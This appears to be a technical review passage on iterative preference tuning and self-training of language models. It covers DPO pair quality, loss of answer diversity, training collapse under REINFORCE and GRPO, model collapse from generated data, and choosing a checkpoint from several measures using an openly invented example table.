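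Pairs with a wide difference in quality can also be poor training data. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used the correct option of a medical exam question as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs left Qwen2.5-7B 14 points and Phi-3-mini 8 points below their SFT versions. The paper attributes the drops to picking the wrong options at random, because nearly correct ones would have taught the models more. Developers who keep old rejected answers should therefore refresh them every few rounds, and they should check that the chosen answers aren't simply longer.

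### Answers that users disliked

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence for keeping rejected answers fixed. It uses about 11,000 conversations in which a user showed dissatisfaction with a chatbot's reply. That reply is the rejected answer in every round. The chosen answer is a new one from the current policy, which is given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve.

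The comparison isolates the effect of the rejected answer fairly well. In the version of iterative DPO run on this data, the policy wrote the chosen answer the same way as in DRIFT, but it also wrote a new rejected answer each round, without seeing the complaint. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 before this training. Iterative DPO and SPIN both peaked after one round and then declined over the next four. DRIFT reached 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

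No labeller checks the assumption that the new answer is better than the disliked one. This assumption should become more accurate as the policy improves, unlike SPIN's assumption about its reference answers.

Length again accounts for some of the gain. After two rounds on all the complaints, the 7-billion-parameter model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 9.0 points, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 3.0. On UltraFeedback pairs, the raw rate rose by 2.8 points while the controlled rate fell by 2.6.

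### Higher accuracy with fewer kinds of answer

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@10 is 97%. After training, it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen to 50%, but pass@10 has fallen to 50%, because further attempts don't solve any problems that the first one missed.

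In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for this kind of loss in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models answered common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and programming tasks. After initial SFT, each model wrote 50 answers to every training problem in each round. The researchers checked these against known solutions, then trained the models with SFT on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation.

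Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. Mistral scored 61.8% on GSM8K after the initial SFT. Its score rose to 68.9% with further rounds of SFT, 71.0% with rounds of DPO, and 72.8% with rounds alternating the two.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether Mistral had learned to solve new problems. They took the problems it solved only after the later rounds and gave them to the earlier model, which solved nearly all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to pick correct answers it could already write, which agrees with the sharpening account.

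This evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely in mathematics or programming, though a model can still reach a correct number through faulty reasoning.

Variety fell with all three methods. Wu and colleagues measured it by the share of distinct word sequences in 50 answers, the average similarity of the answers' meanings, and, in mathematics, the share of distinct equations. Variety fell even among the correct answers, so the drop was not limited to wrong answers, where it might be welcome. DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than SFT.

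To measure performance on unfamiliar problems, the researchers trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell with SFT rounds and with alternation, but rose with DPO. The researchers argue that DPO achieved this gain by making the model worse at the hardest problems, because the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But that gap can widen without any loss on hard problems. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on easy problems and stays at 10% on hard ones, the relative gap grows from 80% to 83%.

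DPO can also reduce variety when it lowers the probability of rejected answers, depending on where that probability goes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier research on a "squeezing effect", in which most of this probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. Other good answers may then lose probability even though no labeller rejected them.

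Lost variety is hard to recover inside the self-training loop. An approach that the policy takes in 10% of its answers has a 52% chance of appearing at least once among seven samples, but an approach it takes in 1% has only a 7% chance. A labeller can't reward an approach that the policy no longer produces, and as the remaining answers grow more alike, the preference pairs also lose contrast. Prompts that get nearly identical answers are better left out of the next round.

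### Training past the peak

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded answers more likely. A program ran each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0, so the experiment involved no preference labels.

In one diagnostic run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and then fell to near zero by step 200. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the policy and overwrote its general ability to write code. Neither over-optimization nor exploiting faulty tests can explain the collapse, because the training signal itself fell.

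A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Lin trained the model in three stages of 50 steps each. Without a penalty, the stages ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a constant penalty they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with a penalty that increased with each stage they ended at 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin thinks the penalty tied the policy to the damaged model from the end of the previous stage. If so, the original model would have been a safer reference, but this test didn't include it.

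The diagnostic run used a single random seed, so Lin also ran longer chains with several seeds. Each chain had ten stages of up to 20 steps. Under the early-stopping rule, each stage after the first starts from the previous stage's peak checkpoint and is limited to about three steps beyond the step at which that stage peaked. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a variant of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same problem.

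| Training, 7-billion-parameter model | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled plain REINFORCE's final score, though both intervals overlap with REINFORCE's. Neither improved on the untrained model, which scored 25.0%, so the best policy after ten stages of training was probably no better than the one Lin started with. In most of these chains, a developer would have done better to keep the original model.

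Under GRPO, pass@1 still fell by an average of 16.5 points between a stage's peak and its end, compared with 17.6 points under REINFORCE. But less of the damage carried over to the next stage than under REINFORCE. One run that combined GRPO with early stopping scored about 33% in the eighth and ninth stages and then 0% in the tenth. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on clinical questions also collapsed, between steps 250 and 500 at every setting tried.

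The size of the collapse in Lin's experiments is uncertain. The longer chains never reproduced the fall from 81% to near zero, and their stages peaked at only 34% on average. After five stages, plain REINFORCE scored 12.3% in one evaluation but 41.5% in a separate evaluation of final checkpoints.

Even so, the results show that correct labels don't make it safe to keep training. Preference tuning may cause degradation at a different point, since a typical round of DPO makes one pass over a fixed set of pairs, but it can also overfit. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks, with pairs filtered by known correct actions. One configuration overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The best criterion for selecting a checkpoint was whether the chosen answers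 had become more likely than under the reference model. The gap between chosen and rejected answers was less informative, which is consistent with the earlier DPO example.

### Early stopping with noisy measurements

Early stopping depends on finding the peak in a held-out measure, but the highest score in a noisy series usually overstates the true value. Lin simulated a rule that stopped each stage after three successive declines and counted the highest score so far. This gave 34.2% on the plain REINFORCE runs, but when Lin trained with a similar rule, the chains ended at 22.2%. Part of the difference probably comes from lucky readings that the simulation counted as real progress.

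A restart experiment has the same problem. Lin trained for another 20 steps from checkpoints at steps 50, 100 and 150 of the diagnostic run. The restarted runs ended at 81%, 77% and 0% pass@1, which makes the choice of checkpoint look decisive. But average pass@1 over the 20 steps differed little, at 27%, 31% and 24%.

### Model collapse and the original data

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a different process, in which each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarizes their work this way: the models' own output increasingly contaminates the training data, and the range of what they produce shrinks. Rare kinds of text are most at risk because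 a finite sample may contain none of them, in which case the next model never sees them.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse happens when each generation's text replaces the earlier data. They argue that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample, and the next generation draws its sample around that estimate. Every sample adds a random error with variance $v$. If only the latest sample is kept, the errors accumulate, and after $n$ generations the variance is $nv$. If all the samples are pooled, the $n$th sample is only $1/n$ of the data, so its error adds $v/n^2$. The total is

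$$v\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right),$$

which never exceeds $1.65v$. After ten generations, the variance is $10v$ with replacement and $1.55v$ with pooling.

Keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't make the generated text useful. In the pooled case, the error never falls below that of the original sample, however much text the models add. Zhang and colleagues also cite Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that even a very small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because an error can stay bounded without shrinking.

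Preference tuning differs from this process because a labeller selects among the model's answers. This selection adds new information if the labels are right, whereas unfiltered text only repeats what the model already produces, with added sampling error. Zhang's small Constitutional AI model, which repeated emojis, is closer to the unfiltered case because SFT trained it on faulty revisions that nobody had removed. Mixing original human-written answers and human-labelled pairs into each round takes little effort and preserves examples of what the policy might otherwise lose, although it can't correct wrong labels on new answers.

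### Choosing a checkpoint from several measures

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe four rounds of self-rewarding training, in which the current policy labels the pairs for the next round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's average score, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Labeller's accuracy on 500 fixed human labels | 72% | 72% | 71% | 66% | 60% |
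| Outside win rate over the starting model | 50% | 56% | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| Average length, in words | 210 | 230 | 255 | 340 | 450 |
| Distinct answers out of eight | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Harmful answers to 500 harmful requests | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

The developer measures the outside win rate, controlled for length, on 1,000 prompts it never used for training. An evaluator from an unrelated model family judges the answers. To count distinct answers, the developer samples eight answers to each of 200 open-ended prompts, always at the same temperature, and groups those that make the same points.

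The developer should keep the model from round 2. Round 4 has the highest labeller's score, but that score is an unreliable basis for choosing because it keeps rising even while the outside win rate falls. Round 3's outside win rate is only one point above round 2's, with a margin of error of about three, and round 3 is clearly worse on harmful answers and variety. Harmful answers more than doubled, from 13 to 30 out of 500, and the policy now gives fewer than four distinct answers in eight attempts. From the start to round 2, harmful answers rose by only three, which could be due to chance.

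The drop in labeller accuracy from 71% to 66% is also a reason not to continue from round 3. By the $2a-1$ rule, the labels now carry about a quarter less signal. The drop is unlikely to be noise, since the labeller judged the same pairs each time. If the labeller had changed its verdict on 15% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.4 points, which is smaller than the 5-point drop.

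A frozen outside labeller's accuracy on fixed pairs would stay the same in every round, so it would not reveal degradation. The developer would instead need people to label new pairs from each round's policy, and should also keep counting refusals of harmless requests.

The round 2 model's measured win rate is probably a little too high, because the developer chose that model partly for its score. If four checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would overstate the true win rate by about 1.6 points on average. A final test on new prompts, with people judging at least some of the answers, would give a less biased estimate.
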